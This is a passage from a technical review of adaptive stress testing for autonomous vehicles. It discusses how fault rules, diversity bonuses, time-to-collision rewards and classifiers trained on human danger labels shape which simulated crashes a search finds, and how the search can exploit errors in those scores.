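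The full model adds a duty to evade. When another driver does not respond properly, a car must brake or steer out of the way if it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else.

### Crashes the car should have prevented

Corso and colleagues apply the proper-response rules to every time step of a run and compute *f*, the fraction of steps in which the car behaved improperly. A collision now counts as a failure only if *f* exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. If a run lasts 40 steps and the car fails to brake as it should in the last 10, *f* is 0.25, so the collision counts if the threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3. This measure may exclude a collision in which the car drives properly for a long time and then makes one fatal mistake in the last half-second, because *f* is then small.

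They also replace the miss distance in the penalty with *f*, assuming that a run with more improper driving is closer to a collision that counts. The published formula subtracts a multiple of *f*, which would steer the solver away from improper driving. This contradicts the paper's stated aim and is probably a misprint.

They set lengthwise braking to 0.7g and the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay. They trained a neural-network solver with each reward on a scenario with one pedestrian, drew 1,000 runs from each solver and kept those that ended in a collision. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly before every collision, in most cases for more than 25% of the steps.

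This result shows that the solver can learn to satisfy the new term, but it does not by itself show that the crashes are more useful, because the same rule guided the search and scored its results. Two example runs are more informative. With the standard reward, the car slows down and a pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. With the RSS reward, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, which never stops because of noise in its sensor readings. An engineer would want to know about the second crash, but the solver added that noise, so the driving software may have responded sensibly to false readings. RSS is applied here to the car as a whole, so it cannot distinguish a bad decision from a bad measurement.

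The experiment also leaves out the duty to evade. The car that a pedestrian hit from the side counted as responding properly because it did not move sideways. Under the full RSS model, it might have been at fault if it had room to steer away. Two of the researchers, Peter Du and Katherine Driggs-Campbell, later used RSS to assess crashes found with a classifier trained on human judgements.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a term for fault changes what a search finds. It applies the fault test to the attacking car instead of the car under test. On a simulated two-lane highway, one adversary learns to cause collisions. A collision is *valid* if the adversary left a safe distance when it cut in or braked and did not ram the other car from behind. A valid collision earns 30 points, and an invalid one incurs a penalty that grows with how far the adversary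 fell short of the safe distance.

Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method 4,000 evaluations on each of two driving systems. A learning adversary rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm, which improves fixed sequences of manoeuvres by combining and altering the best ones. The adversary rewarded for valid collisions found more valid failures than both. Learning therefore outperformed the genetic algorithm only when the reward matched what the testers wanted. The comparison relies on the researchers' own definition of a valid collision. The adversary that did worst was also an earlier team's design, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

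### A bonus for unfamiliar crashes

To discourage the solver from repeating failures, Corso and colleagues measure the dissimilarity between the paths in two runs. They cut each path into the same number of segments, average the positions within each segment, and take the mean distance between matching averages. If two paths have four segments each and the matching averages lie 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres apart, the dissimilarity is 1.5 metres. When the solver finds a failure, it receives a bonus proportional to the average dissimilarity between the new run and the best failures found so far. The tester chooses the scale of the bonus.

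The researchers ran the tree search again on the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, for the same number of iterations. A failure here means the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
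| Second car moves too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two weaknesses that the standard search had missed. In four runs the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and in six the second car followed too closely. The search still found 15 failures (60%) that the car could not have prevented, because this reward does not take fault into account. Corso and colleagues left combining the two terms to future work.

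The bonus also has drawbacks. It competes with the penalty for unlikely disturbances, so the search may favour an unusual crash over a likely one and no longer aims at the most likely failure. The reward for a given crash also changes during learning, as the list of failures grows. Distance in metres is only a rough guide to whether two crashes have different causes. Two cars that follow the same path at different constant speeds have a dissimilarity of zero, even if one crashed because it was going too fast. If a pedestrian walks into a stopped car two metres further along the road than in an earlier crash, the new crash earns a bonus, although the engineer learns nothing new from it.

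Humeniuk and colleagues group similar failures after the search. They describe each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and compare two failures by counting how many events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. About 200 failures per driving system, from which they had already removed near-duplicates, fell into about 12 groups. A raw count of failures can therefore be much higher than the number of different problems a search has found.

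The choice of heuristic also affects variety. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares MOSAT, an earlier method that scores how close vehicles come to each other, with a newer search that explores conflicts between vehicles. MOSAT found its first collision after 7 steps on average, compared with 12 for the newer search, but it found fewer types of collision (9 compared with 11).

### Forty vehicles on a four-lane road

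The crosswalk car could only speed up or slow down in its lane. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a four-lane road with 40 vehicles and a speed limit of 25 metres per second. The system under test builds on the Intelligent Driving Model, but also accounts for the car behind it and can change lanes. For each surrounding vehicle, the solver chooses one of five manoeuvres: move one lane left, move one lane right, accelerate, slow down, or keep a constant speed.

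Their reward uses *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their present course and speed. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 8 seconds. Trinh and colleagues turn this into a danger score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the time is at or below a threshold, and otherwise the threshold divided by the time. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the score in this example is 0.25. The safety score is 1 minus the danger score. At each step before the run ends, the reward is

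λ × (danger to the ego vehicle) + (1 − λ) × (safety of the surrounding vehicles).

The danger term is the logarithm of the average danger score between the ego vehicle and up to six neighbours. The safety term takes the logarithm of each neighbour's average safety score with respect to the vehicles around it and averages these logarithms. The danger term draws other vehicles towards the ego vehicle, and the safety term keeps them from crashing into one another. The final reward is the same as at the crosswalk, except that it uses time to collision instead of distance.

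This reward gives the solver feedback at every step, but it has no term for the probability of the disturbances. The solver therefore no longer searches for the most likely failure, and realism depends on the safety term and the choice of λ. To choose λ, Trinh and colleagues tried 11 values and compared the resulting mix of crashes with reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes in California. About 52% of the reported crashes were rear-end collisions and 26% were lane-change collisions. The closest match was λ = 0.8, which produced 56% rear-end and 22% lane-change collisions. Several other values came nearly as close, and a realistic mix of crash types does not make any individual crash likely.

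They then compared this reward with the one that Koren and colleagues used at the crosswalk and with versions that drop one of the two terms.

| Reward | Crashes | Of these, with collisions between other vehicles too | Of these, other vehicle behind in the ego vehicle's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | 665 | Not reported | 436 |
| Danger and safety (λ = 0.8) | 1,087 | 223 | 611 |
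| Danger only (λ = 1) | 888 | 238 | 520 |
| Safety only (λ = 0) | 766 | 11 | 541 |

The combined reward found 63% more crashes than the older one. Its crashes also happened at higher speeds, most often at 20 to 25 metres per second, compared with 10 to 15 for the older reward. Trinh and colleagues say the safety term helps because vehicles that crash into each other stop, which leaves fewer to challenge the ego vehicle. The table supports this explanation. Excluding runs in which other vehicles also collided, the reward for safety alone found 755 crashes and the reward for danger alone found 650.

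This reward does not depend on fault. In 611 of the 1,087 crashes (56%), the other vehicle was behind the ego vehicle in the same lane. Under RSS, the rear vehicle is normally responsible for such a crash unless the one in front has just cut in, so more than half of the crashes may be of the kind that Corso and colleagues set out to exclude. Under the older reward, the share was higher, at 66%, but the number of such crashes was lower, at 436.

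### What the tester must know in advance

All of these terms depend on numbers that the tester must choose before the first run. In the RSS example, a following distance of 40 metres is safe if the response time is zero but unsafe if it is one second. The same crash could count as a failure under one setting and not the other.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much the safe distance between two cars depends on braking. With both cars at 25 metres per second and a response time of half a second, the safe distance is about 40 metres if the rear car brakes at 0.6g or better and the front car at no more than 1g. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, and falls to 1.4 metres if the rear car brakes far better than the front car. Braking also depends on tyres, brake wear, slope and curves,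 and a car cannot measure most of these for the vehicle ahead.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car brakes at 1g from 30 metres per second and the front car at 0.5g from 25. The rear car stops in a shorter distance, so with no response delay the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains about 2.6 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if it started any closer than that. Their corrected formula covers such cases.

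Better measurements would not settle every parameter value in RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that assuming the front car can brake very hard makes the model safer but the driving extremely timid, and they want regulators to choose the value. A tester who uses RSS to define failure is therefore also deciding how much caution to expect from a driver.

The verdict on fault depends on the choice of rule as well as the numbers in it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated crashes and used three models to judge whether a careful driver would have avoided each one. The share judged avoidable was 97.1% under the RSS standard, 88.7% under a model from a United Nations regulation and 79.7% under a Japanese model. All three agreed that the crash was avoidable in 73.8% of cases and unavoidable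 in 2.2%, so they disagreed on about a quarter of the crashes. Simpler rules can differ even more. Under the classification in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the car is at fault in any contact with a vulnerable road user, which would include the pedestrian who walked into the side of a passing car.

Hand-set limits can also fail in situations that the tester did not consider. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a collision avoidable if, at some point in the two seconds before impact, the car had at least five metres of free space beside it or enough room ahead to stop. They say they chose these limits themselves rather than taking them from a standard. Suppose a car drives at a steady 30 metres per second into a truck parked in its lane, with no free space on either side. Two seconds before impact it is 60 metres away, and by their formula it needs 71 metres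 to stop. The rule therefore classifies the crash as unavoidable, even if the truck was visible from half a kilometre away.

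## Two definitions of a critical state

Adaptive stress testing normally uses rewards that need either a probability for each disturbance or a measure of how far it departs from normal behaviour. Both are hard to supply when the disturbances are whole manoeuvres by cars that react to one another. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) faced this problem on a simulated three-lane highway and replaced likelihood with a score for how critical each moment is. They tried two definitions of "critical". The first is based on how much the ego vehicle's next choice matters, and the second on whether a person watching would call the scene dangerous.

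### Eight cars with five manoeuvres each

At every step, for each of the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle, Du and Driggs-Campbell's solver picks one of five manoeuvres: move left, move right, accelerate, brake or carry on. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 possible disturbances per step.

The crosswalk studies could score a pedestrian's acceleration by its distance from the average. This doesn't work for manoeuvres such as "move left" and "brake", which are categories with no average and no measurable distance from "carry on". A tester could assign penalties by hand, perhaps 1 for braking and 3 for a lane change, but the search would then rank failures by those guesses.

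The tester could instead estimate probabilities from recorded traffic. If the eight drivers acted independently in a given state, this would take 32 numbers, four per vehicle, since the fifth probability follows from the other four. But drivers do not act independently. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other and each brakes in 5% of steps. If they were independent, they would brake together with a probability of 0.0025. If the second driver brakes nine times out of ten when the first one does, the true probability is 0.045, or 18 times higher. The same error at three steps of a run would make the estimate for the whole run too low by a factor of nearly 6,000.

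A table that captured every dependency among the drivers' choices would need 390,624 numbers for each state, and most of the combinations would never appear in any recording. A model that predicted the choices one at a time, each from those already predicted, could use far fewer numbers, but someone would have to build it and check it against real traffic.

Trinh and colleagues gave the surrounding cars the same five manoeuvres but left probability out and relied on time to collision. Du and Driggs-Campbell argue that a hand-written heuristic like this is hard to design without limiting the kinds of failure the search can find. They assume that failures develop from a series of unsafe moments, and that an engineer learns more from a run with many such moments than from a run with few. Their search therefore looks for runs in which the ego vehicle drives badly much of the time, even if the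 surrounding traffic is improbable, rather than for the most likely failure.

### When the choice of action matters

The definition based on the vehicle's own choices comes from research on trust in robots. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted to help people decide when to rely on a robot controlled by a neural network. Nobody can check what such a robot would do in every state, but in most states the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. A car alone on a highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, whereas a car behind a braking truck must brake at once. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed showing people only the states in which the robot's choice matters.

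They call a state *s* critical when

max Q(*s*, *a*) − average Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *a* ranges over the robot's possible actions and *t* is a threshold. These Q-values belong to the driving policy and estimate its own future reward, unlike the solver's Q-values, which estimate how well a disturbance serves the search. The left-hand side is what the robot expects to lose by acting at random instead of choosing its best action.

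Huang and colleagues also considered a definition that uses only the policy's action probabilities. A state is critical if their *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they are spread, falls below a threshold. The entropy is 1.61 when five actions are equally likely, but 0.22 when one has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each. This definition works only if the policy acts at random when the choice of action matters little, because a policy that always picks a single action has zero entropy everywhere. The researchers trained their policies with a method that rewards randomness, but still found the Q-values more reliable.

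In a preliminary test of the idea, 72 people recruited online judged policies for the video game Pong. Most saw a set of supposedly critical states that contained at most one mistake, and the rest learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less. Showing a state that wasn't really critical, or leaving out one that was, did not significantly change participants' ratings.

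The main study had 60 participants and two neural networks that steered a car past slower traffic. The better network crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Participants saw each network in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute drive. They then said how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001), and the other two groups were not. They also rated the better network higher on trust, but the difference was not statistically significant.

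The result supports using critical states to compare two policies, though it rests on a single pair. It does not show that the states are dangerous. Huang and colleagues wanted people to see what the *policy* treats as critical, including its mistakes. If a car's network has not learned that stopping at a red light matters, its Q-values there will be nearly equal, and a person may notice that red lights are missing from the set. In an automated search, the same mistake would produce a low score at red lights, so the score would do little to guide the solver to the place where the car is most likely to fail.

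### Safe but critical, doomed but not

Du and Driggs-Campbell describe two situations in which the Q-value definition gives the wrong answer for a failure search. In one, the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance with a car on either side. In the other, the ego vehicle is about to crash whatever it does. The table adds two simpler situations for comparison, with illustrative Q-values and a threshold of 3.

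| Situation | Carry on | Move left | Move right | Accelerate | Brake | Average | Gap between best and average | Critical by Q-values | Dangerous to an onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Truck ahead brakes hard | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 6 | −2.8 | 8.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Safe following, cars on both sides | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | Yes | No |
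| Crash now unavoidable | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | No | Yes |

The only good option for the car with neighbours on both sides is to carry on. Changing lanes or accelerating could cause a collision, and braking could lead the car behind to hit it. The gap of 6.4 is well above the threshold, although nothing is wrong. Cars are often in this position in dense traffic, so a solver rewarded for the gap could earn that reward by surrounding the ego vehicle with well-behaved neighbours.

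The gap is zero in the unavoidable crash because subtracting the average Q-value removes whatever all the actions have in common. Lowering every Q-value in a state by 100 would leave the gap unchanged, so the gap measures how much the actions differ but not how bad they all are.

This case harms a search less than it might seem to. If braking a second earlier would have prevented the crash, the gap was large at that point, and the solver had already earned reward for bringing the car there. If the car could never have prevented the crash, the gap may never have been large, which would suit a tester who wants only failures the car could have avoided. The case of the safely following car is harder to defend. When Du and Driggs-Campbell used the gap as a reward, the failures they found contained only slightly more unsafe driving than those found with a simple distance heuristic.

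The definition also depends on what the ego vehicle perceives. If a sensor error makes a gap of 10 metres look like 40, the network computes its Q-values for a gap of 40 metres, so the state looks harmless even though the error makes it dangerous.

A tester also needs access to the Q-values. Driving software trained by some kinds of reinforcement learning has them, but the Intelligent Driver Model doesn't, and a supplier may not reveal the Q-values of a closed product. The scale of Q-values depends on the reward used in training. Doubling that reward doubles every gap, so a threshold that suits one driving system may be meaningless for another.

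### What an onlooker would call dangerous

Du and Driggs-Campbell instead propose showing people moments from simulated runs and asking whether each is dangerous. A state is critical if a person who can see the whole scene says it is. This definition handles both problem cases as intended, counting the car about to crash as critical but not the car following at a safe distance. An onlooker can also account for things the ego vehicle has missed, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a truck.

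This definition needs no access to the driving software, so it suits black-box testing. It needs labels instead, and people have to produce them. It measures how dangerous a moment is, but not whether the ego vehicle caused the danger or could still escape it. An onlooker may also judge by what a human driver could manage and call a gap dangerous that is adequate for a computer with a much shorter response time. (Other researchers avoid human judgement by defining a critical state through the estimated probability of a crash.)

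Du and Driggs-Campbell record each label as 1 for dangerous or 0 for not dangerous. They do not report who assigned the labels, how many people took part or how often they agreed. If two careful people would often label the same moment differently, the search depends on who did the labelling.

### How far people agree about danger

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because two people who each call 95% of moments safe will agree about 90% of the time even if they label at random.

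How much human labellers agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled the same driving scenes, with a kappa of 0.93 for the presence of a stop sign, 0.69 for traffic density and 0.33 for visibility at an intersection. Judging whether a moment is dangerous is more like judging visibility than checking for a stop sign.

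*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) has the task most similar to Du and Driggs-Campbell's. Betschinske and Peters ran a simple automatic emergency braking system on drone footage of traffic, and three people with a background in automotive engineering watched replays of 204 moments when it would have braked. The three raters used a five-point scale to judge whether the situation was critical, whether they would want the car to brake, whether a collision would otherwise have followed, and whether braking was correct overall. All three gave the same answer about 70% of the time, and alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across the four questions. These ratings are borderline, since 0.67 is usually taken as the minimum for acceptable reliability and 0.80 as the mark of strong agreement.

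Betschinske and Peters attribute part of the disagreement to the view from above, which showed moving boxes and little of what a driver would see. Some errors were oversights. The raters had instructions to flag any event in which the outlines of two road users overlapped. The recordings contained 38 such events. Each of the three raters flagged between 50% and 97% of them, and one event was missed by all three.

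Training helps people label danger more consistently. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked five people whether a planned path added any danger compared with an expert driver's path in 151 difficult real scenes. Three of the five were researchers on the project, and they reached a kappa of 0.71 after leaving out scenes marked "unsure". The two outsiders were less consistent. Two of the researchers had at first been nearly as inconsistent as the outsiders, but they improved once the instructions included more worked examples. Such examples make labels more uniform by teaching everyone the idea of danger held by whoever chose them.

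Disagreement also limits what a model can learn from the labels. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict the labels, and it was right on 72% of held-out scenes. When they removed the scenes the three researchers had disagreed on, a model of the same size got every held-out scene right. The test set was small, but this suggests that many of the first model's apparent errors came from scenes with no agreed answer.

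People agree most about the risk of a driving scene when it is very low or very high. In *RISEE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 101 people in a driving simulator rated the risk in 179 scenes of merging highway traffic from 1 to 5. In most scenes, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.6 and 1.2 points. The ratings were unanimous for only two scenes, one in which the car drove at constant speed with no vehicle ahead of it, and one in which it forced its way off a ramp and nearly hit two vehicles. These may be the same typical safe and typical critical scenes that participants had been shown beforehand as reference points. Opinions split over a car that crossed several lanes in a row. It kept a safe distance from all other traffic, but it broke Chinese traffic rules and ended up close to the guardrail.

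A spread of this size matters when the label must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a scene's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and that a rating of 4 or 5 counts as dangerous. About 29% of people would then label the scene dangerous, so a single rater's label would depend largely on who was asked. The search score matters most in these middling scenes, because it has to distinguish the moments that are starting to go wrong from many that look just as ordinary. A tester could ask several people and use the share who say "dangerous" as the label, but this would cost several times as much.

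Even labels that people agree on may reflect something simpler than danger. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings of short motorway clips from 2,164 people. They removed sets of ratings that did not follow the group's pattern, so their data can't be used to measure how far people agree, but they do show what people respond to. When the car ahead braked, the following distance had an effect size of 0.32, where 1 would mean it explained all the variation. Speed had an effect size of 0.02 and the strength of the braking 0.006. Part of the difference is explained by the ranges tested, since distances varied fivefold and speeds only from 80 to 120 kilometres per hour, but braking had the smallest effect even though it varied fourfold, from gentle to very hard.

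If people judge danger mainly by distance, a classifier trained on their labels may learn little beyond a distance heuristic. More encouragingly, Wu and colleagues found that participants' ratings only partly matched two formulas based on the vehicles' movements, one of them time to collision. The researchers think this is because people also noticed lane markings, guardrails and other drivers' turn signals.

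## A classifier trained on human judgements of danger

A search goes through far more states than people could judge, so Du and Driggs-Campbell train a neural network on a sample of states labelled by people to predict the label of any other state. During the search, the network scores each state between 0 and 1, and this score becomes part of the solver's reward.

### Collecting and labelling the examples

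Some of the training examples come from random simulations, and others from adaptive stress testing with a purely heuristic reward. Finding dangerous states through random simulations is slow. If one state in 50 is dangerous, people must label 5,000 states to get 100 dangerous ones, which takes about seven hours at five seconds each. A heuristic search reaches dangerous states more often, so the same amount of labelling yields more of them.

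The heuristic also affects which dangers appear. A search guided by the distance to the car ahead tends to produce many cases of following too closely and fewer of, for example, a car cutting in from the left. The random runs partly correct for this. If a type of danger appears in neither the guided nor the random runs, the network has no examples of it and may score it as safe.

Du and Driggs-Campbell then cut each run into separate states, and people label whether each state is dangerous at that moment, regardless of how the run ends. If the ego vehicle follows a truck too closely for ten steps without crashing, people can still label all ten states dangerous, whereas a record of crashes would omit them.

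### What the network receives

In the highway tests, the network receives 29 values for each state: the ego vehicle's current manoeuvre (1 value), the manoeuvres the solver has chosen for the eight nearest vehicles (8), and the two-dimensional positions and velocities of the five nearest vehicles (20). The driving software receives the same positions and velocities.

The network receives less information than a person watching the scene. For the sixth, seventh and eighth nearest vehicles, it receives a manoeuvre but no position, so it cannot distinguish a car that brakes ahead of the ego vehicle from one that brakes behind it. Two scenes with different labels can therefore have identical inputs, and the network can at best return a score between the two labels. The input also covers only a single step, so it does not show whether a neighbouring driver has been weaving for the last few seconds.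 Du and Driggs-Campbell suggest that future classifiers could use images of the scene to capture more of these relations.

Relying on the ego vehicle's own observations also loses some of the advantage of asking an onlooker. If a truck hides a motorcycle from the ego vehicle, people may label the scene dangerous, but the classifier's input doesn't include the motorcycle. The general method lets a tester add the simulator's internal data, though, where these are available.

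### Scores from a Bayesian network

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*. For a label *l* of 0 or 1 and a score *p*, the loss is

−*l* ln *p* − (1 − *l*) ln(1 − *p*).

If people labelled a state dangerous, a score of 0.9 gives a log loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If people labelled seven out of ten indistinguishable states dangerous, the average loss is lowest when the classifier scores each of them 0.7. Disagreement among labellers therefore tends to produce scores in the middle of the range.

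An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight, so it always returns the same score for the same input. It may return 0.95 for a scene unlike anything in its training data, with no sign that this is a guess. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights. Training starts from a broad distribution and concentrates it on weights that fit the labels. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can calculate the exact distribution for a neural network, so researchers use approximations. Commonly, they search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact distribution.

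To score a state, the program passes it through the network *n* times, each time with a new set of weights drawn from the distribution. Suppose five passes return 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean μ is 0.8, and their variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.02. When many labelled examples resemble the state, the passes should give similar scores, so the variance should be small. For an unfamiliar state, weights that fit the labels equally well can give very different scores.

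Du and Driggs-Campbell use the variance as a stand-in for the classifier's confidence. It captures only what Feng and colleagues call model uncertainty, which comes from limits such as too little training data, and not data uncertainty, which is inherent in the examples. If the training set contains a thousand nearly identical scenes and people labelled half of them dangerous, every pass should return about 0.5. The variance is then close to zero, although people are evenly split on whether such scenes are dangerous.

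### What balancing does to the scores

Even a heuristic search visits mostly safe states. If 500 of 10,000 labelled states are dangerous, a network that scores everything as safe is right 95% of the time, and the rare dangerous examples have little influence on training. Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore separate the dangerous states from the safe ones, shuffle both sets, and merge them in balanced numbers. The simplest way to balance them is *undersampling*, which here would keep all 500 dangerous states and a random 500 of the safe ones, but discard nine-tenths of the labels that people spent time producing.

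Balancing also affects calibration. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the states it scores at 0.8, about 80% are dangerous. A network trained on the balanced set learns that half of all states are dangerous, when the true share is 5%, so its scores are too high. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, give a formula from earlier research for undoing the effect of undersampling:

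corrected score = *r* *p* / (*r* *p* + 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the network's score and *r* is the fraction of safe examples kept, here 500/9,500 or about 0.053.

| Score after balancing | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.8 thus corresponds to a 17% chance that people would call the state dangerous.

Studies in other fields have measured this overestimation. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a study of medical predictions, found that models trained on balanced data strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome and were no better at telling the two outcomes apart. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in classifiers built from decision trees. On a dataset with about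 three common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the gap from 0.022 to 0.123. On a dataset with a ratio of 70 to 1, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because only about 50 training examples were left.

The effect on a failure search is smaller than one would expect from these figures, because the correction never changes the order of two states. A solver that only had to pick the more dangerous of two states would be unaffected. But the solver adds up scores over a whole run, and the correction can change the order of two runs. If one run has steps that score 0.95 and 0.05, and another has two steps that score 0.60, the second has the higher total, 1.2 against 1.0. After correction, the first run leads by 0.50 to 0.15. A balanced classifier can therefore steer the search towards long stretches of middling scores and away from a single moment of serious danger.

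Liu recommends recalibration, which fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities on data held back from training. When used after a different balancing method, recalibration reduced the gap from 0.061 to 0.021. In a failure search, however, no single mapping stays correct, because the share of dangerous states changes as the solver learns to reach them. It may be 5% in the first runs and much higher later. Du and Driggs-Campbell do not report how well calibrated their classifier is.

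### The combined reward

The reward has three cases.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle has crashed | 0 |
| Time has run out without a crash | Minus infinity |
| The run is still going | (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²*h*(*s*) |

Here *h*(*s*) is the distance along the road from the ego vehicle to the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane. The tester chooses the constant β so that the classifier's part of the reward is of similar size to the heuristic. With μ = 0.8, σ² = 0.02, β = 20 and *h* = 10, the reward for one step is

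0.98 × 20 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 10 = 15.68 + 0.20 = 15.88.

Du and Driggs-Campbell rely on the classifier where its passes agree and fall back on the heuristic where they do not, to avoid giving the solver a misleading signal when the classifier has little confidence. The formula has several consequences that they do not discuss, which follow from the mathematics, not from their experiments.

The fallback is weak because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches that value only if half the passes return 0 and the other half return 1, and even then the classifier keeps three-quarters of the weight. If an untrained network returned scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance would be 1/12, and the heuristic would have a weight of only 8%. Multiplying the variance by four would let the weight run from 0 to 1 and would raise the heuristic's weight here to 33%. The heuristic's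 effect on the reward also depends on the size of *h*. If the next car is 100 metres ahead, a weight of 8% still adds about 8 points.

A second problem is the sign of the heuristic. The printed formula adds *h*, which is a distance, so a larger gap increases the reward. In a state with a variance of 0.1, widening the gap from 10 to 50 metres would add 4 points, whereas a search for failures should reward smaller gaps. The general reward formula earlier in the same paper subtracts its heuristic, so this one probably omits a minus sign. Reversing the sign changes the worked example only slightly, from 15.88 to 15.48, but the sign is critical in the study's baseline, where *h* is the entire reward for each step.

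The step rewards also favour long runs. In the standard reward with discrete disturbances, each step contributes the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. Here almost every step raises it. Ignoring the variance, a run with 10 steps that each score 0.9 collects 180 points before the crash, whereas a run with 40 steps that each score 0.3 collects 240. Even a step that scores 0.05 adds a point. The solver therefore scores highest by delaying the crash until just before time runs out. This partly suits Du and Driggs-Campbell, who want failures with many unsafe moments, but the total can grow while the share of unsafe moments falls. To favour a higher share, a tester could subtract a constant such as 0.5 from μ, so that safe steps lower the total.

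The infinite penalty is impractical in a tree search if the solver averages the rewards of all runs through a branch, as in the aircraft study, because one harmless run permanently sets that branch's average to minus infinity. A working program would need a large finite penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 and a run has at most 40 steps, each worth at most 20 points. A branch where 20% of runs crash then has an average of at least −8,000, and a branch where 10% of runs crash has an average of at most −8,200, so danger scores cannot reverse their order. When branches are compared by their averages, the classifier therefore mainly affects the choice between those that lead to crashes about equally often.

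The reward contains no probability term, since Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped the goal of finding the most likely failure. All eight neighbouring drivers can change manoeuvre at every step without penalty, so the highest-scoring result may be a crash that would never happen in real traffic. The human labels do not correct for this, because people label how dangerous a scene is, not how plausible. A tester who needs plausible failures would have to check the results afterwards against a separate model of traffic.

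### How a search exploits errors

A classifier that is right about most states can still mislead a search, because the solver looks for states with high scores, including safe states that the classifier wrongly scores as dangerous. Suppose the labelled examples include many close gaps at high speed but hardly any traffic jams. The network may then give a score of 0.9 to a car crawling along five metres behind another. With β = 20, the solver earns up to 18 points a step by boxing the ego vehicle in at walking pace.

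Selection makes such errors worse even if they are random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes a search that draws *K* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *e*, the selected candidate's score is too high by at most *e*√(2 ln *K*) on average. If *e* is 0.1, this limit is 0.21 with 10 candidates and 0.37 with 1,000. A state that should score 0.4 could therefore be selected from 1,000 candidates with a score of nearly 0.8.

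A search over many steps repeats this kind of selection many times. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) examines programs that solve mathematics problems step by step, with a learned model scoring each partial solution. Partial solutions that can no longer lead to the right answer often outnumber those that can, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck. One bad choice is enough to ruin the solution, so small risks compound. With a 2% risk at each of 40 steps, the chance of at least one bad choice is 55%.

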